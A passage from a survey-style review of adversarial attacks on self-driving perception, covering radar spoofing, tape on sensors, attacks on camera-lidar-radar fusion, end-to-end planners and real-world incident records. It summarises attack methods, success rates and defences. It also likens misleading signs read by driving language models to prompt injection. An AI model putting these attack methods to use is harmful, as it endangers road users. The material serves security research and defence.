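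Later studies had more control over the result. According to Khan and colleagues, Sun and others (2021) used radio signals to create phantom obstacles, and Nallabolu and another researcher altered the apparent speed of objects, which can make a self-driving system misjudge whether a vehicle is braking or accelerating. Sun's team tested its attack outdoors and with Apollo. Other groups misled radar without a transmitter, using objects wrapped in metal foil or tags made of metamaterial, a material engineered to reflect waves in unusual ways.

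Hunt and others went further in 2024 with MadRadar, which can make the radar lose a real vehicle as well as report a false one. Most earlier radar attacks required the attacker to know the chirp's settings in advance. MadRadar estimates them from the radar's transmissions and adapts its false signals to them. Like the laser tracker, it exploits the sensor's need to transmit.

These experiments show that radar can report objects that don't exist, miss ones that do, and give the wrong speed. None yet gives success rates at each distance for a fast-moving car, as the 60 km/h lidar test does. Few groups study attacks on radar. Three of the seven radar studies in Khan and colleagues' table suggest combining radar with other sensors as a defence, which moves the problem to the software that compares their readings.

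### Tape over a lidar or a camera

In August 2026, a team from Munich presented the Perspective-Shift Attack, which affects lidar and cameras in the same way. The attacker places special tape over the sensor, as Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. Both sensors are on the outside of the car, and drivers rarely check them.

The name suggests that the tape changes the direction light seems to come from. If a transparent layer bent light by one degree, an object 30 metres away would appear about half a metre to one side, which might be enough to make a parked car seem to be in the lane or a cyclist seem to be outside it. A lidar's timing protections wouldn't help, because the pulse and its echo would both be real.

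*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes a similar attack on cameras alone, in which scratches on the lens change the estimated distance. It points out that such an attack travels with the car. A patch on a road sign affects every vehicle that passes it, and a laser has to stay aimed at its target, but a damaged or covered sensor keeps affecting the same vehicle after the attacker leaves. Defending against this kind of attack means inspecting the sensor instead of looking for suspicious things on the road.

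The tape attack requires contact with the vehicle, which makes it less practical against moving traffic than a sticker on a sign. But this requirement gives lidar no advantage over a camera, because both rely on light arriving from the object's direction, and a layer on the outside of either sensor can redirect that light.

### Comparing the sensors

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
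| Access | A printed pattern, object or light in view; contact for lens damage or tape | A laser aimed at the sensor, a mirror or shaped object in view, or contact for tape | A radio transmitter nearby or a specially made reflector |
| Knowledge | Often the detector's parameters, but also most of the black-box attacks | Pulse timing for false objects; little or none for HFR | The chirp's settings, which MadRadar can estimate |
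| Field tests | Production cars reading signs; a car steering itself by altered lane markings | A human-driven car at 60 km/h; a self-driving vehicle at 5 and 15 km/h | A Tesla's radar and outdoor tests of research systems |
| Protection in the sensor | Little against altered objects; a proposed check for inconsistent exposures | Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting | Unpredictable chirps would make false objects harder to create |

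Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, which seems to support the idea that the other sensors are stronger. Part of the difference comes from what a black-box attacker is allowed to know. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* calls its attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the detector, although the attacker still has to know the lidar's timing. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues call HFR black-box because it doesn't need the timing. Khan and colleagues' table lists Sato's lidar study as white-box, even though both lidar papers from Sato's group include HFR. Their broader point still holds for cost, because an attacker can try a camera pattern with a printer and no special equipment.

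The evidence mostly suggests that lidar was harder to study than cameras, not safer. Researchers increased the number of false points from ten to 6,000 and the speed of the target from 5 to 60 km/h, and much of this progress came from better equipment. Newer lidars are safer in one important respect, since nobody has shown that an attacker can use a laser to make them detect a chosen object that isn't there. They are much less safe against attacks that hide real objects, which are more dangerous if a pedestrian is in the road. Pulse fingerprinting helps, but the adaptive attack has overcome it in stationary tests.

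Cameras seem easier to attack in everyday conditions. A printed pattern needs no power, aiming or timing, and can affect every passing car. The difference is smaller when the attacker uses a mirror or a shaped object against lidar. A camera pattern that is cheap to make may also fail, as the attacks on production cars in the previous section show.

Radar is the least certain case. The way it measures gives it no protection that lidar lacks, and the few teams that have tried to attack it have managed to add, remove and alter the objects it detects. Its small share of attack research is therefore more likely due to neglect than to radar being harder to attack. But it isn't clear how well these attacks would work on the road, because they haven't been tested on fast-moving cars or on radars that vary their chirps.

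## Whether sensor fusion and end-to-end driving move the target

Researchers who have fooled one sensor often recommend checking it against another. Of the 48 perception studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 propose sensor fusion as a defence, and two of those 16 describe attacks on fusion. The papers often give no evidence that fusion would stop the attack they describe.

If sensor fusion does stop attacks on cameras and lidar, much of the published work on them describes a problem that fused systems have already solved, and the weak point must be somewhere else. End-to-end driving differs in that a single network may have no separate perception module to attack.

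### What a fusion rule accepts

Suppose an attack fools a car's camera detector in 30% of attempts and its lidar detector in 30%, independently. If the late-fusion rule reports an object whenever either detector finds one, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian, which has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of working. But creating a false pedestrian only requires fooling at least one, which has a 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% chance. A rule that requires both detectors to agree swaps the two figures. With a third sensor that is fooled equally often and a majority vote, both chances are about 22%.

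The software also has to match the lidar's projected box with the camera's, usually by their overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box

Say the rule accepts a match when the overlap is more than 0.5. The camera sees a real car 20 metres away and draws a box of 90 by 75 pixels around it. If an attacker makes the lidar detect a false car on empty road to one side, the overlap is zero and the rule rejects it. If the false car is 25 metres away, directly behind the real one, its projected box is 72 by 60 pixels, because things look smaller from farther away. That box fits inside the camera's box:

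overlap = 4,320 ÷ 6,750 = 0.64

The rule accepts the match, so the system places the car 5 metres too far away. When a false car is in line with the real one, the overlap is roughly the square of the ratio of the nearer distance to the farther one, so this rule would accept a false car anywhere between about 14 and 28 metres away. The example assumes that the lidar detector reports the false car in place of the real one, which does happen in experiments.

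In early fusion, a network learns from examples how to combine sensor data. It has no written rule of this kind, so engineers can't simply look up which disagreements between sensors it will tolerate.

The percentages at the start hold only if the two sensors fail independently. Researchers who attack fusion mainly try to make the sensors fail together, or to make a false reading from one sensor fit a true reading from the other.

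### An object that both sensors miss

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted one physical object that neither a camera nor a lidar would detect. A sticker barely affects lidar, and nobody had shown that lasers could fool camera-based driving models. An object's shape affects both sensors because it changes where the laser pulses land and how light and shadow fall in the camera image.

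They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the points on its surface by small amounts. In simplified form, the calculation was:

minimise camera confidence + lidar confidence + penalty for shapes that are hard to print

Each point could move by at most 2 centimetres along each axis. The calculation needed white-box knowledge of both networks and averaged over many positions so that the object would stay hidden as the car approached.

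Cao and colleagues attacked networks from Apollo and Autoware, which both use late fusion with hand-written rules. They counted an attack as successful only if the camera and lidar networks both missed the object, so no rule for combining their results could have recovered it. They tested 100 recorded road scenes in which the networks always found the normal object. Both networks missed the altered cones and benches in every scene, and the altered toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes. The precise shape mattered, because random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes.

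In a simulator, Apollo drove into the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for a normal cone in all 100. Hitting an ordinary plastic cone would do little harm, so the danger depends on what an attacker puts inside the altered one.

The physical tests were more limited. A lidar on a vehicle detected an early design, an altered cube, in 1 of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. The team lost access to the vehicle before it was ready to test camera and lidar together, so it used a miniature road in a laboratory, with a small printed cone, a lidar and a phone camera. Both networks missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions. The experiments didn't include early fusion.

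The shapes also worked about 75% of the time against combinations of networks they weren't designed for. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the team built all four combinations from two camera networks and two lidar networks, so each combination shares a network with two of the other three.

### False points behind a real car

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the networks and doesn't tamper with the camera. It exploits the fact that a single image doesn't directly measure distance. A box around a car in the image corresponds to a long pyramid in space, called a frustum, which starts at the camera and widens with distance. The real car could be anywhere along it, so false lidar points inside the frustum agree with the image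 even though they are at the wrong distance.

Hallyburton and colleagues first tried the simpler attack, which places false points without regard to the image. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion algorithms tested. The fourth was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

They then simulated more than 75 million frustum attacks on recorded scenes, against three lidar-only and four fusion algorithms. An attacker could create a false object near almost every car between 15 and 60 metres away, though one fusion algorithm resisted somewhat better beyond 40 metres. In one example, 20 false points were placed 7 metres behind a car that had 238 real points, and the algorithm reported a car at the false position and none at the true one. A random cluster of false points worked about as well as one shaped like a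 car.

"Almost every one" may overstate how often a real attack would succeed, because the researchers counted a car as vulnerable if at least one of the many combinations of distance and number of points worked. A real attacker would have to choose a combination in advance without knowing which would work.

The team had to rebuild two existing defences from their published descriptions, and both did poorly. The first looks for laser pulses that seem to pass through a detected object, which would suggest that nothing is there. It missed at least 92% of the frustum attacks, because the real car in front already blocks most of the pulses. The second examines the shadow behind an object. It caught more attacks but also rejected between 64% and 97% of real objects when the team applied it to the four fusion algorithms.

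Hallyburton and colleagues also moved the false points gradually over several frames. In one case, after one second, the tracker estimated that the car ahead was accelerating away, although it was keeping the same distance. A cruise-control system that relied on this track would close the gap. In a separate test with simulated sensor data, Apollo, the eighth algorithm, detected false points as a nearby object and made an emergency stop.

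In a physical demonstration, a laser placed false points behind a real car and moved them nearer or farther. However, the laser and the target lidar both stood still, and the lidar was an old model, the Velodyne VLP-16. Some newer lidars randomise their timing, which would probably do more than fusion to stop this attack.

### Coordinated attacks on several sensors

Adding radar is an obvious response to an object that camera and lidar both miss. Cao and colleagues thought it might help, but pointed out that an object's shape also affects radar echoes. Zhu and others attacked all three sensors in 2024, in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. In their survey, Khan and colleagues report that the objects used in this attack combine reflective material such as metal foil with adversarial patches, and can get past the checks that compare one sensor with another.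 They class the attack as white-box.

Khan and colleagues propose a coordinated attack in which an infrared pattern makes the camera system detect a false pedestrian while false lidar points produce a matching detection in the same place. They call it grey-box because the attacker would need only rough knowledge of how the two sensors line up. In their digital test, the software detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

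This is poor evidence about fusion, because the paper shows only one example and uses PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues class as a lidar-only detector. Khan and colleagues describe it the same way in their own background section. The false lidar points could have produced the pedestrian without the image.

### Fusion that relies mainly on one sensor

A car can have two sensors and still depend mostly on one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with five published algorithms, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth. They applied black-box disturbances to either the camera or the radar data from a public driving dataset and left the other sensor's data unchanged. They disturbed the camera data with several kinds of blur and a distortion from an extra lens, and the radar data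 by giving points the wrong depth, adding false points or removing real ones.

The algorithms were much more sensitive to camera disturbances than to radar disturbances. The strongest ordinary blur lowered both object detectors' standard accuracy scores by about a quarter, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered them by about 3%, and no radar disturbance lowered them by more than 8%. Even the mildest vertical motion blur made one depth algorithm's average error three and a half times as large, while the worst radar disturbance increased the depth algorithms' errors by 13% to 21%.

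Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms work. A camera image is dense and a radar point cloud is sparse, so the networks learn to depend mostly on the image. The object detectors commonly find candidates in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. This filters out many false radar points, but it also means radar can't help much when the image is bad.

The radar results may understate the risk, because the disturbances were meant to degrade performance in general, not to create or hide a particular object. Lidar points placed without regard to the camera image also had little effect on fusion, until researchers placed them where the image already showed a car. Radar echoes placed with similar care might also do more harm.

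Zhou and colleagues suggest that a fusion system should keep estimating how far it can trust each sensor. One signal is the disagreement between their distances:

disagreement = |camera distance − radar distance| ÷ (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

If the camera puts an object at 30 metres, give or take 3, and the radar puts it at 45, give or take 1, they disagree by 15 metres, which is 3.75 times their combined margin of 4 metres. Something is clearly wrong, but this ratio doesn't show which sensor to believe. The researchers propose comparing both readings with a forecast from earlier frames, but they haven't tested any of this as a defence.

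In these algorithms, the camera was still the main target after radar was added. Attacks on camera-lidar fusion also target perception, but they require either a shape that affects both sensors or a false reading that fits a real object.

### From steering networks to jointly trained planners

End-to-end driving is an old idea. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list ALVINN, from 1988, as an early network that turned camera images into steering, and DAVE-2, from 2016, as a later one. Attacks on such networks can aim directly at the steering angle s that the network calculates from an image x:

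maximise |s(x + δ) − s(x)|

As in attacks on detectors, δ is the change to the image, but the attacker no longer has to work out which false detection would cause a dangerous turn.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise several early examples. Without knowing the network's internals, Boloor and others painted lines on the road at bends and junctions that made a car turn the wrong way. Pavlitskaya and others put a printed patch beside the road, which made the car steer towards it and crash. In *DeepManeuver*, Stein and others altered a billboard so that a car left the road or hit something. These count as attacks on perception if classified by input, but on planning or control if classified by output.

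Newer end-to-end designs often train their internal stages together with the planner by minimising a combined loss, roughly:

total loss = detection loss + map loss + forecast loss + planning loss

A conventional planner receives only boxes, labels and forecasts, but in many joint designs it also receives the network's internal features, which contain much more detail. An attacker could therefore use an altered poster to shift the planned path by a metre while the detection stage still reported every vehicle correctly. Testers would miss this attack if they checked only the detections, and the path alone wouldn't show them where the error started.

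Joint training may also make attacks easier to calculate, because white-box attackers use gradients and hand-written rules often have none. Cao and colleagues got around this problem with Apollo's fusion rules by suppressing detection in both networks separately. If the whole system is one trainable network, the attacker can calculate directly how each pixel affects the path. But a network that learns to drive well may also learn to ignore errors that don't affect driving, which would make many detection attacks useless.

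The boundary between modules is already unclear. Gupta and Passerone treat networks that build a bird's-eye view from several cameras as 3D detectors, while Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list BEVFormer, a network of this type, under planning. Posters and camouflage that misled bird's-eye-view detectors in recent tests could also affect a planner that uses the same view, but a wrong detection doesn't establish that the car would take a wrong path.

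### Driving models that read

Some recent driving models combine vision with language. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues name DriveVLM, CarLLaVA and VLM-AD, which use a broader understanding of the scene to help with planning. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list EMMA, a multimodal language model, among end-to-end designs.

A conventional sign classifier chooses from a fixed list, so it can't do much with a temporary board that says "Bridge closed, use Mill Lane". A language model might interpret the board correctly, but it might also act on a false one. An attacker would then need only a board and some plausible words, rather than a gradient or a strange pattern.

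This resembles prompt injection, a familiar problem in chatbots and AI agents, where a model reads a document and treats a sentence in it as an instruction. The problem is harder on the road because signs are supposed to give instructions, so a car can't ignore all the text it sees. It has to determine whether a sign is official, whether it applies to this lane and whether it fits the map and the behaviour of other drivers. People make the same judgements, and a convincing false detour sign would fool many of them too. The software has a more serious weakness if the model follows text that no sensible driver would, such as a T-shirt slogan telling drivers to speed up.

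It is also unclear which module such an attack would target. The model may read every letter correctly, so that perception in the narrow sense works, but then misjudge what the words should mean for driving. Khan and colleagues list altered colour, text and shape as one type of adversarial patch, but they describe it as a way to fool object and lane detectors.

### What redundancy still costs an attacker

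Redundancy still gives some protection. Placing false lidar points without regard to the camera image rarely worked against most fusion algorithms, and misleading radar data had little effect when the camera image was good. Designing the shaped cone also required very detailed knowledge of the system under attack. When Cao and colleagues searched for a shape without using gradients, they succeeded in only 9% of scenes, even with twice as many attempts.

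Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that nearly every attack on a multi-sensor system in the papers they reviewed required white-box knowledge of the network. Yet those papers divide fairly evenly between systems with several types of sensor and systems with one, which the team takes as a sign that fusion remains vulnerable. The split reflects which systems researchers chose to attack. Because papers usually report the attacks that worked, it doesn't show that both kinds of system are equally easy to attack.

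Filtering the sensor data takes little computation but gives only limited protection. Smoothing the camera and lidar data cut the altered cone's success rate from 100% to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. An attacker who knew about the filter could probably design an object that gets past it, as has happened with similar filters for images. Retraining a camera network on altered benches reduced the success rate of the bench attack to 69%.

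A separate safety system can detect obstacles that the main software misses. Many cars have automatic emergency braking, sometimes based on radar or ultrasonic sensors. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. If that rate applied to their cone, emergency braking would have prevented about 40 of the 100 simulated collisions, which would help but be far from enough. However, the rate comes from ordinary tests, in which the obstacles weren't designed to evade detection.

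How much a separate check helps depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the main system. Waymo uses a separate layer to verify the paths its planner proposes. If such a layer detects obstacles independently, an attacker has to fool it too. If it relies on the same object list as the planner, it can reject an obviously unsafe path but can't account for a cone missing from the list. For a driving model that reads text, a check against the map and traffic rules should stop the most absurd instructions, but a plausible false detour might still pass.

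### How surveys should count these attacks

A single column for the target can't describe these attacks. Surveys could instead record where an attack enters, which output first goes wrong and how far the researchers followed the effect:

| Attack | Enters through | First wrong output | Furthest effect tested | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Both detectors | Collisions in a simulator | White-box |
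| Hallyburton and colleagues | Lidar | Object's position or existence | Emergency stop in a simulator | Black-box |
| Zhou and colleagues | Camera or radar | Fused objects or depth | Accuracy on recorded data | Black-box |
| Boloor and others | Camera | Steering | Car turning the wrong way | Black-box |

Fusion belongs in its own column, as a property of the system under attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues already do this by separating single-sensor from multi-sensor systems. Khan and colleagues' survey instead lists "fusion" as a category alongside camera, lidar and radar. Three of the seven papers in the fusion category attack only one sensor, so counting them there slightly understates how often researchers attack that sensor.

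Surveys should also put end-to-end driving in a separate category and report perception's share with and without it, because the difference can be large. Counting the seven end-to-end papers in Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' set as attacks on perception would raise perception's share from 62% to 95%.

For a jointly trained planner, researchers should report the internal detections and forecasts as well as the final path. A survey could then count an attack under perception if the detections went wrong first, and under planning if only the path went wrong. If the network has no readable stages, "end-to-end" is the most precise label available. Attacks that use a misleading sign the model reads correctly should have their own label, since a better camera or a more accurate detector would not prevent the mistake.

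## Whether real attackers choose the same parts

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Criminals, vandals and contest hackers choose targets for other reasons, and the records suggest that they mostly don't attack perception. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a security assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, found no recorded attack aimed directly at the AI inside a vehicle, but noted that such an attack would be difficult to prove or attribute.

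### Recorded incidents by entry point

The most detailed figures for 2025 come from Upstream, a company that sells cloud-based security monitoring to the car industry. Its *Automotive & Smart Mobility Global Cybersecurity Report 2026* (2026) covers 494 publicly reported incidents. Some incidents had more than one entry point, so the shares for each entry point add up to 128%.

| Entry point | Share of incidents |
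|---|---|
| Vehicle communication systems (telematics) and cloud servers | 67% |
| APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests | 18% |
| Infotainment | 11% |
| Charging equipment | 8% |
| Electronic control units inside the car | 7% |
| Third-party apps | 6% |
| Mobile apps | 3% |
| Wireless keys | 2% |
| GPS | 2% |
| Driver-assistance systems | 2% |
| Bluetooth | 2% |

An attack on perception would most likely be classed under driver assistance, which accounts for only about ten incidents. Some of those may have been demonstrations, because well-meaning "white hat" hackers were behind 29% of all incidents. If so, the count of ten could be consistent with the NIS Cooperation Group's finding of no recorded attacks on onboard AI.

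Many of the 494 incidents never affected a car's driving. Upstream found that 68% involved a data or privacy breach and 44% were related to ransom demands, so the theft of a customer database can count as one incident, just as a vehicle hijacking can. Some ransom demands do involve control of a vehicle. WardsAuto describes a case from mid-2025 in which attackers used a companion app to take over cars' ignitions and door locks, then demanded payment from the locked-out owners.

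The table also can't be compared directly with the research surveys, because it sorts incidents by entry point, while most surveys sort papers by the module that fails. For example, an attacker could enter through a server and then disable pedestrian detection. Even so, the routes differ greatly, since cyber-layer attacks dominate the recorded incidents but made up only 11.1% of the research attacks that Shen and colleagues counted.

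Upstream's total of 494 reports is probably far too low. ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) says it is likely a small fraction of the real number. VicOne, another security company, recorded 405 incidents in the first quarter of 2026 alone, but it also covers transport and logistics firms. Attacks on wireless keys are probably undercounted, since the police may well record a car stolen through its key signal as an ordinary theft.

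The 2% for GPS is also about ten incidents, and it doesn't separate jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal, from spoofing, which replaces it with a false one and can mislead localisation. Ten public reports in a year are too few to show how often either affects road vehicles.

Lists of software flaws have a different bias. They mostly collect faults that a programmer can fix, so they tend to miss problems like a detector's weakness to stickers, which isn't a single fault. But they can also reveal common targets that researchers overlook when they work from theory. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) collected reports of flaws in connected cars and confirmed 649 of them, partly by reproducing them on real vehicles. When it compared these flaws with existing classifications of car attacks, it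 found that the classifications had no place for thirteen types of attack or for the T-Box, the unit that connects a car to the mobile network.

### What contest hackers attack

Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest in Tokyo that pays hackers for flaws the manufacturers don't yet know about. In January 2026 it paid $1,047,000 for 76 flaws (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026), up from $886,250 for 49 the year before (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, 2025).

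The main targets in 2026 were vehicle chargers, infotainment systems and automotive operating systems. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the largest prize, $60,000, went to a team that broke into a fast charger through its charging gun. Another entrant won $40,000 for combining three flaws to break into Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars. None of these attacks involved fooling a camera or lidar.

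This is weaker evidence of what skilled attackers prefer than it seems, because the organisers decide what to pay for. Trend Micro's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* names Tesla as the sponsor and the charger maker Alpitronic, whose product earned the top prize, as a partner. Convenience probably matters too, because judges can see within minutes whether a hacker has taken control of a device on a table, while a fair test of a lidar attack needs a moving car and a closed road.

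### Interference with driverless taxis

People who deliberately interfere with driverless taxis use much simpler methods than researchers do. In Denver, one man stopped Waymo taxis about 30 times after the service began there in September 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that the man pulls in front of a taxi with his own car, places traffic cones around it and throws eggs at it. The cones stop the taxi because its software treats them as marking an area it must not enter.

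The man's motive is unknown, but his car is registered to a company that provides vehicles for drivers at Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage.

Perception seems to have worked correctly in Denver, since the cones and the other car were real. If the taxi has a weakness, it is the planner's caution, which *Too Afraid to Drive* had exploited with objects such as cardboard boxes beside the road. A human driver would also stop for a car blocking the way, but could then get out and move the cones. So the best-documented campaign against driverless taxis takes advantage of planning, which researchers rarely attack.

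Protesters elsewhere have immobilised taxis by using cones to block their cameras, according to Tangermann. This is a basic sensor attack that requires no knowledge of the detector. Upstream's report also includes what it calls the first "robotaxi DDoS", named after attacks that flood a website with requests. Somebody ordered 50 driverless taxis to the same dead-end street. This attack misused the booking service and didn't rely on the cars making any driving error.

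Other attacks don't involve the driving software. People have set Waymo taxis on fire during riots, slashed their tyres and covered them in graffiti. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that endangered a passenger inside a taxi.

Some alarming events involved no attacker. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymo taxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after its cars had trouble in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

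### What the regulators' threat lists include

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for selling new types of vehicle in the EU and some other markets. Its fifth annex lists threats that carmakers must consider. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 methods of attack in the list, most of them concerning servers, communications, software updates and stored data.

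The text published by the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) mentions sensors in only three of these methods. The first is interfering with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and the second is replacing a sensor with an unauthorised one. The third is manipulating the information a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. The list doesn't mention cameras, lidar, radar or adversarial examples. The NIS Cooperation Group writes that the list explicitly covers the spoofing of sensor inputs, which is a generous reading. However, the list is only a baseline, and carmakers must assess other risks too.

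The regulatory list includes false satellite signals as an example of a spoofed message, and the matching remedy is for the vehicle to verify that its messages are authentic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from SAE International argued in 2023 that regulators shouldn't list this example until production vehicles widely had the technology to authenticate satellite signals. Whether regulators list an attack therefore depends partly on whether carmakers can already fix the problem.

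ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked specifically at AI. Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, described five hypothetical attacks and rated the harm each could do and how far it could spread:

| Scenario | Impact | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs or lane markings | Medium to high | Low |
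| Tampering with planning after a remote break-in | High | High |
| Poisoned training data for stop signs | High | Medium |
| Malicious AI update from the carmaker's server | High to crucial | High |
| Jamming, or false satellite signals | High to crucial | High |

The altered sign, the scenario closest to most of the academic literature, has the lowest rating in both columns because it affects only the cars that pass it. The malicious update could also target perception. Dede and colleagues give an example in which it makes a whole fleet unable to detect pedestrians, without the attacker going near a road.

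The newer EU assessment gives adversarial attacks more weight. National experts identified 107 risks and gave 14 of them the highest combined score for impact and likelihood. One of the 14 is changing how an automated driving system works "through adversarial techniques". Two others involve sensors, but only as a way into or out of the car's other systems. Most of the remaining top risks concern the car's control systems, charging, software updates, and suppliers that a hostile government could pressure.

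This high score doesn't independently confirm the researchers' priorities, because the NIS Cooperation Group supports it with research demonstrations, including Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and the lidar attack at 60 km/h. It also cites a 2020 experiment in which a road sign hidden in a digital billboard advertisement made a carmaker's autopilot stop suddenly. The category covers perception, localisation and planning together, so the score doesn't show which worried the experts most.

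### Why perception attacks may be missing from the records

One explanation is that fooling perception earns criminals very little. An attacker who controls a server can threaten thousands of car owners from another country, while an attacker with a sticker has to visit the road and may affect only a handful of cars. Upstream estimates that 61% of the 2025 incidents could have affected thousands to millions of vehicles, devices or services. Someone who only wants to stop a driverless taxi can use cones, as happened in Denver, and doesn't need an adversarial example. The lidar researchers' equipment cost more than $13,000.

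The other explanation is that few driverless cars exist and that nobody would recognise many of the attacks. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, puts Waymo's driverless total at more than 270 million miles, with another 4 million each week. Suppose that nobody has recognised an attack on perception in all that driving. If attacks happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, and people recognise a share r of them, the chance of recording none in M miles is:

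chance of no records = e^(−λ × r × M)

This probability falls below 5% when λ is more than 3 ÷ (r × M), so higher rates are unlikely. If people recognised every attack, the rate could be at most about one per 90 million miles, or one every five months at Waymo's current mileage. If they recognised one in a hundred, there could be more than four attacks a week with none recorded. These limits are rough because real attackers choose their time and place, but they show that how much we can infer from an empty record depends almost entirely on r.

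There are good reasons to think r is low. Infrared laser pulses are invisible, and a patch that looks like dirt doesn't attract attention. Self-driving cars also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, so an investigator who finds a missed detection has little reason to suspect an attack.

The shortage of driverless cars is a weaker argument, because millions of cars with driver assistance also rely on cameras to find lanes and read signs. Criminals who could profit from attacking perception have therefore had plenty of targets for years. A driver who corrects a sudden swerve probably wouldn't report it as an attack, but a criminal who wanted a ransom would have to tell somebody about the attack. The lack of records is therefore fairly good evidence that extortionists don't use these attacks, but much weaker evidence that saboteurs don't, since they may want the crash to look like an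 accident.

Better crash records would help separate the two explanations. Dede and colleagues recommended that companies keep audit trails so investigators can check how a car reached a decision. To help identify attacks on sensors, those records would have to include the raw sensor data. A list of detected objects shows only that the car missed a pedestrian, but the saved point cloud could contain the random pattern left by a high-frequency laser attack.
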